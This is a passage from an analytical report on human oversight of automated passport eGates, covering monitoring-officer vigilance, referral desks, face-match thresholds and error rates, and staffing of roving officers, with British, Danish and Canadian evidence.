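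This is a clear case of human oversight working, though circumstances helped. The fault was visible from the desk, and an open door is much easier to spot than a false face match. A colleague was also available to look up the result. The officer broke a rule by leaving the desk. British guidance advises monitoring officers to stay at their station, and Frontex forbids them to leave while the gates are active, except in an emergency, and expects them to send assisting personnel instead. The rule makes sense because the officer couldn't watch the other gates on the screen while away. But without a quick way to call a colleague, following it would have meant letting an unchecked passenger walk away.

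### Why attention fades

Psychologists call the loss of performance during long, tedious monitoring the vigilance decrement. *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement* (2008) describes it as slower reactions or more errors the longer someone continues with the task, and sets out two competing explanations. One is boredom, where the task demands so little that the person becomes under-aroused and their attention drifts. The other is fatigue, where sustained watching uses up the person's capacity for attention.

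How a border force should organise the work depends on which explanation is right. If fatigue is to blame, officers should have shorter stints and simpler screens, and quiet spells give them a chance to recover. If boredom is to blame, quiet spells may be the most dangerous time, and a simpler screen could make matters worse by leaving the officer even less to do. Frontex's allowance for longer stints in moderate traffic therefore makes much more sense if officers tire than if they get bored. Swapping tasks every 20 to 30 minutes should help in either case, which is a good reason to enforce the rotation even while the cause is unsettled.

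It's unclear how closely monitoring eGates resembles the tasks in such research. An officer at a crowded airport has faults to log, alerts to answer and colleagues who need her attention. But she probably sees impostors very rarely, so she can be busy all morning and get no practice at spotting them. *Boredom in the Workplace*, a review of the research, links boredom closely to vigilance, attention management and task performance. It also calls for more naturalistic experiments based on real boring jobs. Until someone runs these at a monitoring station, the case for a 30-minute limit rests on general evidence about monitoring and on border forces' experience.

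In the related "out-of-the-loop problem", someone who supervises an automated process but no longer carries it out can lose track of what it is doing. She may be slow to notice when something goes wrong, and must then work out what happened before she can act. "Out of the loop" here refers to her grasp of the situation, not her formal powers, so it can apply to a monitoring officer even though she is "on the loop" by the usual definitions.

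The two problems would look different at a gate. An officer whose vigilance lapses fails to notice that the woman leaving gate four doesn't resemble her passport photo. An officer who is out of the loop might see that the gate has rejected a man but not know whether this was his first attempt, what had failed, or whether he was travelling with the child at the next gate. An officer at a desk would have learned some of this by handling the case from the start. Shorter stints might reduce lapses of vigilance, but they do little for an officer who never had the information, and each new officer has to catch up.

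VTT's researchers then studied border guards at work. Toivonen (2019) reports field studies at 14 crossing points in seven countries, with about 100 interviews or observations, as well as separate work with travellers. BODEGA (2019), an EU project on human factors in border control, used this research to develop a framework of what affects a guard's performance. It includes trust, workload, motivation, skills and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), as well as the traveller, the technology, the organisation, and the legal and social setting.

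The framework is useful mainly as a warning against blaming the individual. The long stints at Luton, for example, came from how managers used their staff, and more training for the officer at the screen wouldn't have shortened them. But managers can't learn from a list of factors how much each one matters, or whether an eighth gate does more harm than an extra half hour at the screen. The project also produced online tools for border authorities. According to CORDIS's *A human impact approach to smarter border control*, an EU summary of the project, access is restricted because much of the material may be sensitive. Border forces may therefore know more about their officers' performance than outsiders can check.

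### Would a simpler screen help?

Frontex considers the amount of data on the screen the key factor in how many gates one officer can supervise. It suggests automating more steps, dropping some functions, and showing only the most important information, with the rest in pop-up windows she can open when needed. It adds that designers should simplify the information she needs for border control, not remove it.

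A screen full of fault codes and routine messages wastes an officer's attention. Toivonen and Kojo advise designers to keep administrative tasks and settings away from routine monitoring, and they warn against giving an officer too many video streams or too many events at nearly the same time. Removing this clutter could leave the officer more time to look at people.

Toivonen and Kojo also want the officer to have all the information she would have in a manual check and to see the required passenger data at a glance. It is hard to do both on one or two monitors with seven gates running, so the designer has to decide which information is most important. The designer might well show a green tick for each accepted traveller and put the photographs in a pop-up. This would work for rejected travellers, because the officer has a reason to open the pop-up. She has no such reason for accepted travellers,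 but she would need their photographs to catch a false accept.

The effect of a simpler screen also depends on how many gates the officer then has to watch. If she keeps five gates, she still has the four seconds per traveller assumed earlier, with fewer distractions. If the border force uses the new screen to justify giving her ten, she has two seconds. She then has less information and less time to judge each traveller, although the station may feel calmer and produce fewer complaints. Frontex presents simplification as a way to raise the number of gates per officer, so the second outcome seems more likely.

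Toivonen and Kojo go further and recommend screens that don't need the guard's continuous attention. Such screens would be a humane response to boredom and fatigue, but they are difficult to reconcile with operator override, which works only while the officer is looking.

A border force could measure how much a simpler screen reduces security. It could send testers through the gates with passports belonging to people who resemble them, then count how many of the testers accepted by the gates are stopped by the officer. It could repeat the test with the old and new screens and with different numbers of gates. Frontex already recommends "white-hat" testing, in which friendly testers try to defeat the system. Including the officer in such a test would give the limit of seven gates a firmer basis than experience.

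## Flagged-case review: what happens to travellers the gate turns away

When the gate rejects a traveller, a referrals officer holds their passport and can ask them questions, which rarely happens to travellers the gate accepts. The officer knows from the start that a check has failed. How much this helps depends on which check it was, because the gate stays shut for worn passports as well as stolen ones.

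### Why the gate stayed shut

The usual triggers differ greatly in what an officer can infer from them about risk. The table's last column gives the response Frontex recommended in 2015.

| Trigger | Likely innocent cause | What else it could mean | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable chip | Wear, a production defect or an expired certificate | Someone has tampered with the passport | Second-line check |
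| Failed face match | Ageing, changed appearance or a poor live photograph | The traveller is an impostor | Officer's decision, with a manual identity check if needed |
| Database hit | An outdated or mistaken record | The traveller is wanted or has no permission to enter | Second-line check if the hit requires intervention |
| Ineligible age or nationality | The traveller didn't know the rules | Very little, though a child alone may need protection | Manual lane |
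| Misuse of the gate | Inexperience or distraction | Occasionally an attempt to get a second person through | Advice first, then a manual check |

Only a failed face match is direct evidence of an impostor, and most travellers who fail it are probably the rightful holders. An unreadable chip points instead to an altered passport, because someone who has altered a passport can't forge the issuing country's digital signature and so has a reason to break the chip. An impostor with a stolen passport wants the chip to work.

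Frontex calls chip anomalies a "red flag", but acknowledges that gates also reject genuine passports for technical reasons such as a missing public key. If a border force sent every worn or defective passport to a second-line check, the officers there would probably spend much of their time on honest travellers, so it seems sensible for an officer at the desk to look at the document first. That officer also has to do the whole face comparison, because a conventional gate that can't read the chip has no photograph to compare with the traveller.

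A database hit might point to an alert for a wanted person or to an old application that no longer matters, so the officer learns little about the risk until she has read the record.

Ineligibility mostly shows that someone joined the wrong queue. Eligibility rules also change. Britain's lower age limit should have reduced rejections for age since July 2026 without any change in risk, so anyone comparing referral figures over time would need to account for it.

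### At the referrals desk

In Britain, the referrals officer sees a code for the failed check on a computer system called Border Crossing. Desk officers can also use it to see watchlists, fingerprint matches, visa and travel authorisation applications, and the result of the chip check, according to *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026) by John Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders. Officers can see which check failed and often look up the record behind it. They probably know less about a failed face match, unless the code also shows how close the score came to the threshold.

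The officer then questions the traveller. If the passport simply didn't scan, she may only need to inspect it, compare the face with the photograph and check the records. If she doubts the traveller's nationality, identity, credibility or documents, Border Force's operating mandate requires her to examine the person further.

At this stage she notifies the traveller, on a form called an IS81, that they are liable to further examination. The traveller may have to sit in a controlled waiting area, guarded by an officer, while she makes enquiries. Officers may also search the traveller's baggage. She then either admits the traveller or, with a more senior officer's authorisation, refuses entry. A traveller can also withdraw before the decision and go back to where they boarded, which the Home Office calls "electing to embark".

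Until then the traveller is supposed to stay where they are, but a shut gate isn't always enough to keep them there. At Stansted, Neal's inspectors saw referrals officers leave their desks without securing the barriers, which made it easier for a passenger to slip away. The officers had neither radios nor desk telephones, so to ask a question they walked to the duty manager's room behind them and knocked on the window, sometimes handing passports over the top. At Heathrow the inspectors saw referrals desks unattended for a significant period.

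For most travellers, being turned away by the gate means a delay. Staff at Luton told the inspectors that many people in the referrals queue were unhappy, especially those whose passports had not scanned properly. These travellers may need only a quick check, but they can wait behind people whose immigration history takes much longer to sort out.

It is hard to find out how long the more serious cases take. Officers must record the time they issue an IS81, but Tuckett found that nobody could extract these times from Atlas, the Home Office's casework system. Border Force gave his inspectors records of 9,271 refused passengers from the first half of 2025. Of these records, 411 had no start time for detention, and another 165 had a detention date earlier than the IS81 that should have preceded it. Border Force therefore can't reliably measure how long it holds people or compare waits for different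 kinds of referral.

Travellers also have limited means of preventing another rejection. In a standard letter, Steve Dann, Border Force's chief operating officer, apologises for delays and tells passengers that the passport office will check a suspect passport free of charge. The check may help someone with a faulty chip, but it won't correct an error in an immigration record, so a traveller with a working passport may be stopped again on the next trip.

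### Outdated records at Luton and Stansted

Many of the passengers at the referrals desks in May 2023 were there because of outdated entries about their applications for settled status. This status lets EU nationals who lived in Britain before it left the EU stay there and use the gates. The gates could keep rejecting a traveller because of an unsuccessful application, even after a later one had succeeded.

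Luton often needed up to four referrals officers as a result. The officers had to question each of these passengers and often detained them briefly while making further enquiries. Stansted had six referrals officers during the inspection. Managers there said their casework had increased by 400% since Britain left the EU and that most cases began with a referral from the gates.

The inspectors had no figures for the share of referrals that came from outdated records, so they relied on their own observations and on what staff told them. The accounts from the two airports agree, though, and would help explain why the inspectors saw nobody use the face-matching cameras at the desks.

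These referrals inconvenience passengers and also affect security. While officers are confirming that a passenger already has settled status, they cannot question a possible impostor or a child travelling alone. Staff told Neal's inspectors that deleting old entries promptly would greatly reduce referrals at both airports.

Neal strongly criticised the records, but none of his six recommendations asked the Home Office to clean them up. In its reply, the Home Office (2024) fully accepted five and partially accepted the one on radios, promising to review what each site needed. It made no commitment on the old settlement applications.

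In October 2025, more than two years after the inspection, the Home Office issued an interim instruction on removing outdated "negative immigration history" from border systems. Tuckett reports that staff still repeatedly complained of unnecessary stops, which suggested that few of them knew about the process. If the process depends on an officer noticing the problem when a passenger arrives, it corrects records one traveller at a time, and only after each traveller has been stopped unnecessarily.

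The new contactless gates probably won't solve this either. They still check immigration information, so an outdated entry could stop a passenger even if the system has recognised her face correctly. The usual second attempt at these gates is to put the passport on the reader, which would not help because nothing is wrong with the passport.

### Why managers need to know the reasons

Until 2021, local managers had a breakdown of referrals in five categories: passengers who were too young, had an ineligible nationality, failed the face check, carried a document the gate couldn't read or used the gate incorrectly. After that, they had only a weekly total.

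A total is of little use for correcting the system, because each cause needs a different remedy. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the gates refer 500 passengers in each of two weeks:

| Reason for referral | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated immigration record | 300 | 100 |
| Failed face match | 100 | 300 |
| Everything else | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

Face-match failures have tripled, perhaps because of a broken light or a new threshold, while someone has made progress on the records. A manager who sees only the last row would miss both changes. The referrals officers might notice them from the codes on their screens, but each officer sees only part of the traffic.

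Managers at the three airports had uses for the old figures. Managers at Stansted had used them when discussing with the airport how many staff it should provide to help passengers at the gates. A manager at Luton said they could reveal a problem with a particular gate. A manager at Heathrow wanted them for the trial that let 10- and 11-year-olds use the gates, but the trial began after the breakdown had disappeared.

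Even the old breakdown may not have been enough. None of its five categories obviously covers a hit on an immigration record, apparently the main cause of referrals at Luton and Stansted. It also showed why the gate had rejected people but not what the officers then found, and a manager would need both to judge whether a trigger is worth keeping. If officers admitted nearly everyone stopped because of an old application, the records or the rule would probably be at fault. If they admitted nearly everyone who failed the face match, the threshold could be too strict or the officers could be missing impostors, and someone would have to re-examine a sample of cases to find out which.

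The Home Office says it has since implemented Neal's recommendation on management information. A new system extracts live data from all ports and produces reports showing the number of transactions at each gate, "more detailed data breakdowns", and daily, weekly and monthly trends. This should help managers find a faulty gate. Neal had also asked for trends in the reasons for referral, but the Home Office doesn't say in its reply whether the reports include them.

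### How officers decide to refuse entry

Tuckett's inspection, carried out between September 2025 and February 2026, followed cases further than Neal's had. It covered refusals at British border posts generally, so it is only indirect evidence about travellers referred from the gates.

Refusals are rare. About 0.03% of the 59 million arrivals by non-British nationals in 2025 ended in refusal and departure, a total of 18,279. This figure overstates the number of decisions officers made, because it includes people found hiding in vehicles and travellers who withdrew. Romanians made up 29% of the total and Bulgarians 6%. Both nationalities can use the eGates, so some of these cases probably began with a rejection there, but the published figures don't separate them.

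The most common reason for refusal, in 53% of the cases with a recorded reason, was that the officer did not believe the person was a genuine visitor. Officers judge a traveller's intentions by questioning them, and their conclusion may have nothing to do with why the gate rejected the traveller. For example, an officer could be checking a passport that wouldn't scan and refuse its rightful holder entry because her account of her trip didn't make sense.

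The inspectors examined 100 randomly selected refusals from the first half of 2025 to see how officers made and recorded such decisions. A manager at the correct level had authorised all 100, but the notes for only two showed that a manager had later reviewed the case or how it was documented. The inspectors found no clearly argued decision recorded in 25 cases, including 12 for which they couldn't find any notes. Twelve refusal notices contained obvious errors.

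None of the 100 refusals was obviously wrong, which is reassuring up to a point. The inspectors did not set out to check whether each decision was correct, and they could not have detected bad reasoning in files that didn't record the officer's reasoning. The sample is also small. If 3% of all refusals were obviously wrong, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05. The result is therefore just about compatible with about 280 obvious mistakes among the 9,271 refusals.

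Authorisation means that a second person considers each refusal before it takes effect, but how much protection this gives depends on that person's experience and training. Some officers questioned whether the managers who signed off refusals had enough operational experience to scrutinise them, and managers reported that their training was inadequate. A manager's approval is also recorded the same way whether she checked the officer's reasons or trusted them.

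Officers seldom learn afterwards whether they judged well. The inspectors received 520 responses to a staff survey, and 68% of those who answered the question about feedback had received none on their refusals work in the previous six months. Gaps in the records would also have made systematic feedback difficult. In the full set of 9,271 cases, 708 had no refusal code, so Border Force couldn't tell from its database the main reason for refusing about one in 13 of these passengers.

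The case files can't show the opposite mistake, where an officer admits someone she should have refused. The inspectors found signs that this may happen under pressure. Staff said managers had pushed them to admit passengers whom officers wanted to examine further, because breaches of queue targets had to be reported to senior management while refusals attracted less attention. These are the officers' own accounts, and some of the passengers may have been entitled to enter. But they show how, even when the gate stops a traveller as intended, a long queue can give the officer a reason to admit them without finding out whether the flag was justified.

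The inspectors also found that officers sometimes had to give the queue priority over travellers who were still under examination, which prolonged those travellers' casework and detention.

Tuckett concluded that the system was "not broken", but that Border Force had no clear aim for its refusals work and no senior leader responsible for it. He wants Border Force to decide which face-to-face checks it will still need once the border is contactless. The Home Office replied that it was considering the effect of less questioning at the border but had not yet measured it. In February 2026 it began enforcing the requirement for an Electronic Travel Authorisation, which added another possible reason for refusal.

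### Canada's inspection kiosks

Canada has more published evidence on which travellers its machines flag. Its airports use primary inspection kiosks, which compare a live photograph with the one on the passport chip (Public Safety Canada, *Facial Verification at the Border*, 2021). Unlike an eGate, the kiosk doesn't let travellers through. They go on to an officer, who can send them to a secondary inspection for customs or immigration reasons. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA, 2026) counted 34.2 million kiosk users in 2025, equivalent to 93% of the year's air travellers.

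In Canada, automated systems made most referrals to secondary inspection. Biometric Update's *Canada border agency investigating possible bias of biometric airport kiosks* summarises internal research that the broadcaster CBC obtained in 2019. Officers ordered only 140,000 of about two million secondary customs inspections at their own discretion. The rest were automatic and came mostly from biometric airport kiosks. Automated systems also made 88% of referrals for immigration inspections.

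Officers overruled the machines on about six in ten referrals. That is far from the passive approval people often fear from human oversight, but it doesn't show that the officers were right. They may have spared honest travellers a pointless inspection, or let through people the machines had correctly flagged. It is also unclear whether the 1.86 million automatic inspections include the overruled referrals. If they do, officers cancelled about 1.1 million. If they don't, the machines originally flagged about 4.65 million travellers.

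Referral rates also differed greatly between nationalities. CTV News analysed the agency's data in 2018 and found that the agency had flagged more than 13% of air passengers with Middle Eastern passports for customs checks and 11% of those with African or Caribbean ones, compared with 2.7% of EU citizens. According to 610 CKTB, a Canadian radio station, the agency's own study found that a Jamaican visitor was ten times more likely than a Danish one to face secondary inspection.

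The agency rejected the suggestion of racial profiling, and its president called CTV's interpretation "misleading and superficial" (CBSA, 2018). The radio station's account attributes the differences to officers, but if most referrals were automatic, the rules in the machines must have contributed a good deal to those differences, and retraining officers would be only a partial remedy.

Errors in face matching could also contribute, since some systems are less accurate for people with dark skin, a problem that members of the agency's evaluation team discussed in emails. But these errors seem unlikely to explain most of the gap, because CTV's figures concern customs checks. As a rough comparison, an American audit reported by HSToday found that officers referred about 23,000 of 51.1 million travellers processed with face recognition to secondary inspection, or about 0.045%. American officers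 may settle many mismatches before that stage, but the rate is still far below 11%.

A higher referral rate doesn't by itself prove unfair treatment, since travellers from different places may break customs rules at different rates. Counting the offences that officers find can also be misleading. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 travellers, and 2% of each group carry undeclared goods. If officers examine a random 10% of the first group and a random 1% of the second, they will find about 20 offenders in the first and two in the second. The first group then looks ten times worse, and officers may feel justified in continuing to examine it more.

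Dividing the offences by the number of examinations would give the same 2% rate for both groups. In practice officers don't choose at random, so the rate also reflects how skilfully they pick people within each group. CBSA's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, which looked at how the agency's work affects different groups of travellers, recommended conducting random examinations and analysing the results to test the beliefs behind referrals. This would inconvenience some travellers who had given no cause for suspicion, but it is the most direct way to learn whether the extra scrutiny of others is justified.

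The evaluation couldn't settle the question because the agency's data made it difficult to isolate why officers had referred or examined someone. It therefore describes its results as "indicative only". Britain's gate managers had a similar difficulty after they lost their breakdown of reasons. The published version of the evaluation includes a table of referral rates by continent, but CBSA has redacted every figure in it.

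The agency has also refused to publish the kiosks' error rates. In IT World Canada's *Canada should stop using facial recognition at border crossings, says legal clinic*, Tamir Israel, who wrote a report on facial recognition at borders, said there was no operational justification for the refusal. His case is strongest for false rejects. Knowing that the kiosks wrongly reject one group of honest travellers more often than another would be of little use to an impostor, but it would help an officer decide how much weight to give a failed match for a traveller from that group.

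## What passes the gate without a flag

A referrals officer can't correct a false accept, because the impostor never comes to her desk. How many impostors get through this way depends largely on the face-matching software and the threshold chosen for it.

The desk also misses travellers whose identities match their passports but whom an officer would still want to talk to. For example, the gate's checks would not detect if a child were travelling with someone who means to exploit her.

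### Ten impostors among 100,000 travellers

Suppose, as an illustration, that 100,000 people use a group of gates and ten of them are impostors. At the chosen threshold, the software rejects 5% of genuine travellers and accepts 10% of impostors. The gates then turn away about 5,000 of the 99,990 genuine travellers and nine of the ten impostors, while the tenth impostor goes through without meeting an officer. Among the people sent to the referrals desk for a failed face match, about one in 560 is an impostor.

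Even referrals officers who never misjudged a face would catch only nine. Real officers would probably catch fewer, because they also make face-matching errors.

The next table repeats the calculation with a looser and a stricter threshold. The error rates are again invented, but they move in opposite directions, as they do with any given software.

| | Looser | Starting example | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
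| Genuine travellers rejected | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Impostors accepted | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Genuine travellers at the desk | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Impostors at the desk | 7 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Referrals for each impostor | 144 | about 560 | about 1,050 |
| Impostors who pass unseen | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

For every 200,000 travellers, moving from the starting example to the stricter threshold stops one more impostor on average and sends another 10,000 honest people to the desk. At two minutes per referral, that takes about 330 hours of officers' time. Whether stopping the impostor is worth that time depends on what the impostor would have done after crossing, which these figures don't measure.

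The looser threshold lets three impostors through instead of one, yet it makes the referrals desk look most productive. One referral in 144 is an impostor, the queue is short, and few honest travellers have reason to complain. A manager who judged the gates by what officers find at the desk could therefore choose the least secure of the three settings.

Impostors who pass are hard to count. In the starting example, the gates accept about 95,000 people, one of whom is an impostor. If officers pulled aside a random 1%, they would question 950 people and have a 99% chance of missing him. Friendly testers of the kind Frontex recommends would be much more informative. If 100 of them tried the gates and ten got through, the border force could roughly estimate how often impostors get through without waiting for a real case.

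Records of known errors are a poor measure of false accepts, because a breach is recorded only if someone notices it. *An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) reports that the Home Office had identified 60 "control breaches" since 2018, in which a gate let a passenger through in error. Most resulted from gate failures. One officer also said that, very rarely, a passenger got through by mistake on the passport of a relative travelling with them, and that staff would stop the passenger if they noticed. The inspectors took the data as a sign that breaches were very rare, which may be true of those people can see, such as breaches caused by jammed doors.

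### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to choose the threshold before any travellers arrive, and it then applies to all of them. In *Border control and blurred responsibilities at the airport*, Møhl (2019) describes how this worked at Copenhagen Airport, where she spent five months with the border police in 2016 and 2017.

The airport company wanted passengers to move faster, partly because people waiting at passport control can't shop. Ceiling sensors tracked everyone in the border area, and a screen showed each person as a dot: white if moving, red if queuing for a desk and blue if waiting at the gates. The company turned this data into figures and graphs, which it used in negotiations with the police over staffing, equipment and the threshold.

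The police wanted to keep to the level that Frontex recommended. In Møhl's example, Frontex recommended a score of 50, a company asked for 42, and the firm that maintained the gates set the threshold somewhere in between. Border guards could see on their screens that people were now passing with lower scores, and knew a technician had changed the setting. But everyone involved found it difficult to say who had made the decision.

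These numbers are similarity scores, and the supplier's representative repeatedly corrected guards who called them percentages. A score of 46 doesn't mean that two faces are 46% alike or have a 46% chance of matching. To find out how many more impostors would pass at 42 than at 50, someone would have to test the software at both settings.

Møhl argues that the single number obscured the parties' unresolved disagreement. That seems right, though compromise isn't improper in itself, since travellers' time matters. The more serious problem is that the airport company had a say in the setting even though it bore much of the harm from slow queues and little of the harm from undetected impostors. A traveller or court would also have struggled to find anyone responsible for explaining the result.

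One officer said that his superiors could turn down the machine's vigilance with a mouse click, but "They can't turn down mine." He was probably too optimistic, since British officers have described managers pressing them to admit passengers when queues were long. But an officer under pressure knows about it and can object, whereas a changed threshold affects every gate at once, and the people watching the gates may not know about it.

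Britain has a more formal procedure. The IT supplier changes the threshold only after a proposal has passed through several levels of approval, ending with ministers. The Home Office told Neal's inspectors that the threshold had stayed the same since 2013. Even so, staff gave the inspectors different answers about who was responsible for it, naming ministers, the team that runs the gates, or "a number of governance structures". During the pandemic, staff at one location suspected that someone had lowered the threshold. The Home Office denied this, but the staff evidently had no way of checking.

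New face-matching software can change the balance between false accepts and false rejects even if the threshold stays the same. When the inspectors reported, the Home Office was planning to install new software that it expected to perform better than the old software at the same threshold. A border force that wants to control the balance of errors needs to approve the error rates as well as the threshold.

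The Home Office's monthly reports suggested a target of less than 8% for referrals from the gates, for all reasons combined. A gate that accepted too many impostors could still easily meet that target.

The watchlist check had its own threshold. The Warnings Index, the British system used until Border Crossing replaced it, compared the biographical details on the passport chip with its entries and reported a match if they were close enough. If the threshold is too loose, officers get false alerts. In Copenhagen, many alerts arose because a surname or part of a document number happened to match a wanted person's. A threshold that is too strict can miss a wanted person whose entry differs slightly from her passport, and she passes like someone with no entry. The Warnings Index dated from 1995, and the unit in charge of it could find no record that anyone had ever changed its threshold.

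### How often the software is wrong

Early European gates wrongly rejected many travellers. *Multi-Spectral Facial Biometrics in Access Control* (Lai, Samoil and Yanushkevich, 2020) reports that the German EasyPASS system, between October 2009 and September 2010, failed to recognise 5% of rightful document holders when set to a false accept rate of 0.1%. Counting all reasons for rejection, it turned away 14% of its 50,000 users. In 2013, false reject rates in several countries ranged from 1.4% in Portugal to 18.2% in Denmark.

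At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the best software on a 2010 benchmark failed to recognise only 0.3% of rightful holders. EasyPASS failed about 17 times as often at the same false accept rate. Lai and colleagues attribute such gaps to airport conditions and untrained users. These rates are out of date because the software has improved greatly, but they show how much laboratory and airport results can differ.

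Britain's Home Office gave Neal's inspectors no documents showing the error rates of the software then in use. The inspectors did see a forecast for its replacement, with a false reject rate below 0.1% and a false accept rate of "around 0.01% (1 in 100,000 imposter attempts)". But 0.01% is one in 10,000, ten times the rate in the parentheses. It is unclear which rate the Home Office meant.

If either forecast held at real gates, about 100 genuine travellers among the 100,000 in the earlier example would fail the face match, along with practically all ten impostors. About one in 11 of these referrals would be an impostor, instead of one in 560, and officers would have good reason to treat a failed match as a serious warning.

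The forecast may be too optimistic about airport conditions, as the benchmark was in 2010. Also, a false accept rate normally describes impostors who don't particularly resemble the photograph, so the rate would be higher for those who do, such as close relatives. The 10% in the example could be reasonable for these lookalikes even if it is far too high for other impostors.

A border force also needs to test its own software, at its own threshold and preferably in its own arrivals halls, rather than rely on another system's figures, because error rates can vary widely. Neal cites a July 2020 test of commercial face recognition by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which compared masked faces with unmasked photographs of the same people. Even the best of the 89 algorithms had error rates of between 5% and 50%, though newer software has improved on those results.

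Error rates can also differ between groups of travellers who use the same gate. Children aged 12 to 17 failed at the British gates more often than any other eligible group, probably because their faces change so much as they grow. Even so, the Home Office's evaluation found that their referral rate was only slightly higher than that of adults. Children of eight or nine may do worse, since their passport photographs could show them as toddlers.

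The inspectors cited academic research suggesting that face recognition can reject people of colour disproportionately. A senior manager in the team responsible for the gates acknowledged the issue and said it had become more noticeable as more nationalities gained access. Developers had built older algorithms on European photographs with less ethnic diversity, and the Home Office expected the new software, trained on a wider range of faces, to improve matters. The Home Office's forecast gives one rate for everybody, so it can't show whether the gap between ethnic groups would close or whether there is a gap between men and women.

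A low overall rate of wrongful rejection can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose the gates wrongly reject 2% of 90,000 travellers from one group and 8% of 10,000 from another. The overall rate is only 2.6%, or 2,600 people, but members of the smaller group are four times as likely to be wrongly rejected. Referral records could reveal this if they included each traveller's group and the reason for the rejection.

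Complaints and referrals couldn't reveal a difference between groups in false accepts. If the software were worse at telling members of one group apart, it would more often accept one of them on another's passport. People in that group would have less protection against someone else using their stolen documents, but they would have no extra delays at the gate to complain about. A border force that monitors fairness through complaints and referrals would therefore miss this difference, which only tests with people from each group would reveal.

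### Searching many records

The new British contactless gates apparently search a gallery of expected passengers, so each face added to the gallery raises the risk of a false match.

Let f be the chance that a face wrongly matches any one record. The chance that it doesn't match that record is 1 − f. If errors are independent, the chance that it matches none of N records is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

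1 − (1 − f)^N

For small galleries this is close to N × f, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the risk. The next table gives the risk for two assumed values of f. A gallery of 300 might hold the passengers of one large aircraft, 30,000 is an example of the "tens of thousands" the head of Border Force mentioned, and ten million would be a national database.

| Records searched | f = 1 in 100,000 | f = 1 in a million |
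|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 26% | 3% |
| 10 million | Practically 100% | 99.995% |

With ten million records, someone who isn't in the database would match an average of 100 people at the higher error rate and ten at the lower one. Software that is excellent at verification can therefore be useless for a national search at the same threshold. To keep the chance of any false match down to 1%, the false match rate per comparison, f, would have to be about one in 30,000 for the aircraft and about one in a billion for the national database.

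Errors aren't fully independent in practice, because some people have faces that resemble many others and a gallery may contain several members of one family. For the average traveller, the chance of at least one false match is somewhat lower than the formula gives, because the false matches are concentrated on fewer people, who face a much higher risk. The average number of false matches stays at N × f.

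The formula also doesn't give the share of ordinary passengers whom a gate would confuse with someone else. If a passenger's own photograph is in the gallery, it will usually get the highest score, so a system that selects the best match will find the right record. The risk is mainly from people who have no record there, because the correct result for them is no match. If the gate opens for one of them, the border records may also show that somebody else has arrived.

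A designer can reduce false matches by searching fewer records, for example by loading only the expected passengers, or by raising the match threshold. A higher threshold causes more false rejects, but these travellers can use the passport reader instead, so the Home Office could set a strict threshold for the search without sending many more people to the referrals desk. It has not made public whether it has done so.

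### Honest passports and hidden intentions

Better face matching can't help with a risk that has nothing to do with identity. As British refusals show, officers often refuse entry because they don't believe a traveller's account of the visit. When a gate opens without a flag, nobody has asked the traveller why she is coming, whether she knows where she'll be staying or who paid for her ticket.

Britain had some evidence of the effect after April 2019, when it began opening the gates to visitors from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Neal's inspectors saw a draft Home Office report that listed fewer refusals of these nationals and fewer counter-terrorism referrals among the consequences of the change. In the first week, there were half as many breaches of the waiting-time target as in the same week of 2018.

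Fewer refusals could mean that officers had been refusing people unnecessarily, or that people they would rightly have refused were now getting in. The inspectors asked for further evaluation. The Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) accepted the request but said there was no current evidence that these nationals posed an increased risk to immigration control. It also pointed to checks after arrival, including those that employers must make. Such checks may catch someone who works illegally, but they are less likely to help a person whose exploiter keeps her hidden.

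Trafficking is the hardest case because a victim may have a genuine passport and a clean record, and may believe that a real job is waiting for her. Charities told the inspectors that gates make victims harder to identify because nobody speaks to them. One organisation said that if protecting vulnerable people were the main purpose of the border, there should be no gates.

The Home Office replied that exploitation has generally not begun when people arrive, so an officer may have little to notice. This is a fair reason not to expect too much of passport checks, but it doesn't show that a conversation is useless. Border Force itself relies on officers to watch for signs of vulnerability in the queue.

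### One roving officer for 30 gates

Border Force created the role of roving officer in 2015, when it began trials of the gates with accompanied children aged 12 to 17. The officer briefly questions anyone who causes concern, then lets them carry on to the gates or sends them to the referrals desk.

The guidance requires a roving officer wherever there are more than five gates and recommends at least two for more than ten. The officer's job has also grown to include immigration and customs offences, other crime and terrorism. Some officers told Neal's inspectors they could combine all this with protecting children, while another said a broader role was a good idea only with more staff.

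Training seems to affect how often officers question and hold passengers. In September 2019, Home Office analysts at Heathrow's Terminal 2 compared a dedicated team, trained to detect suspicious behaviour, with other roving officers. Over three weeks, the trained officers recorded 43 in-depth conversations with passengers and formally held 17 people for further examination. The other officers recorded 18 conversations and held three people. But the analysts had observed the trained team more often and didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. They also measured activity, and a team can stop more people without finding more victims.

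The same exercise suggests that roving officers can speak to only a small share of travellers, so their checks depend heavily on whom they notice. During 27 hours of observation, the two groups approached 340 passengers, or about 13 an hour. Terminal 2 had 15 gates, which could handle 2,700 travellers an hour if each passage took the 20 seconds assumed earlier. Around half of the officers' interactions were with people who weren't eligible for the gates.

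At Stansted in May 2023, Neal's inspectors saw a single roving officer on duty with up to 30 gates open. Assuming each gate handled three people a minute, up to 90 people a minute could have passed. At one point the queue stretched beyond its designated area, and the officer was helping to manage it. Heathrow and Luton also had only one roving officer during the periods observed.

Managers at Stansted confirmed that the gates had sometimes operated without a roving officer, which left the queue unwatched. The problem had been on their risk register for three months running. A local risk assessment required the officer to have advanced personal safety training because of the crowds, and too few staff had it. Heathrow and Luton filled the role, but more than half of the roving officers whom the inspectors saw there were seasonal workers without that training, so a difficult job went to some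 of the least trained staff.

After his first inspection, Neal had asked the Home Office to have enough staff for two roving officers whenever more than ten gates were open. The Home Office rejected only this one of his 15 recommendations outright. It said the guidance would continue to recommend two, but that this might not always be possible and managers on the ground had to decide.

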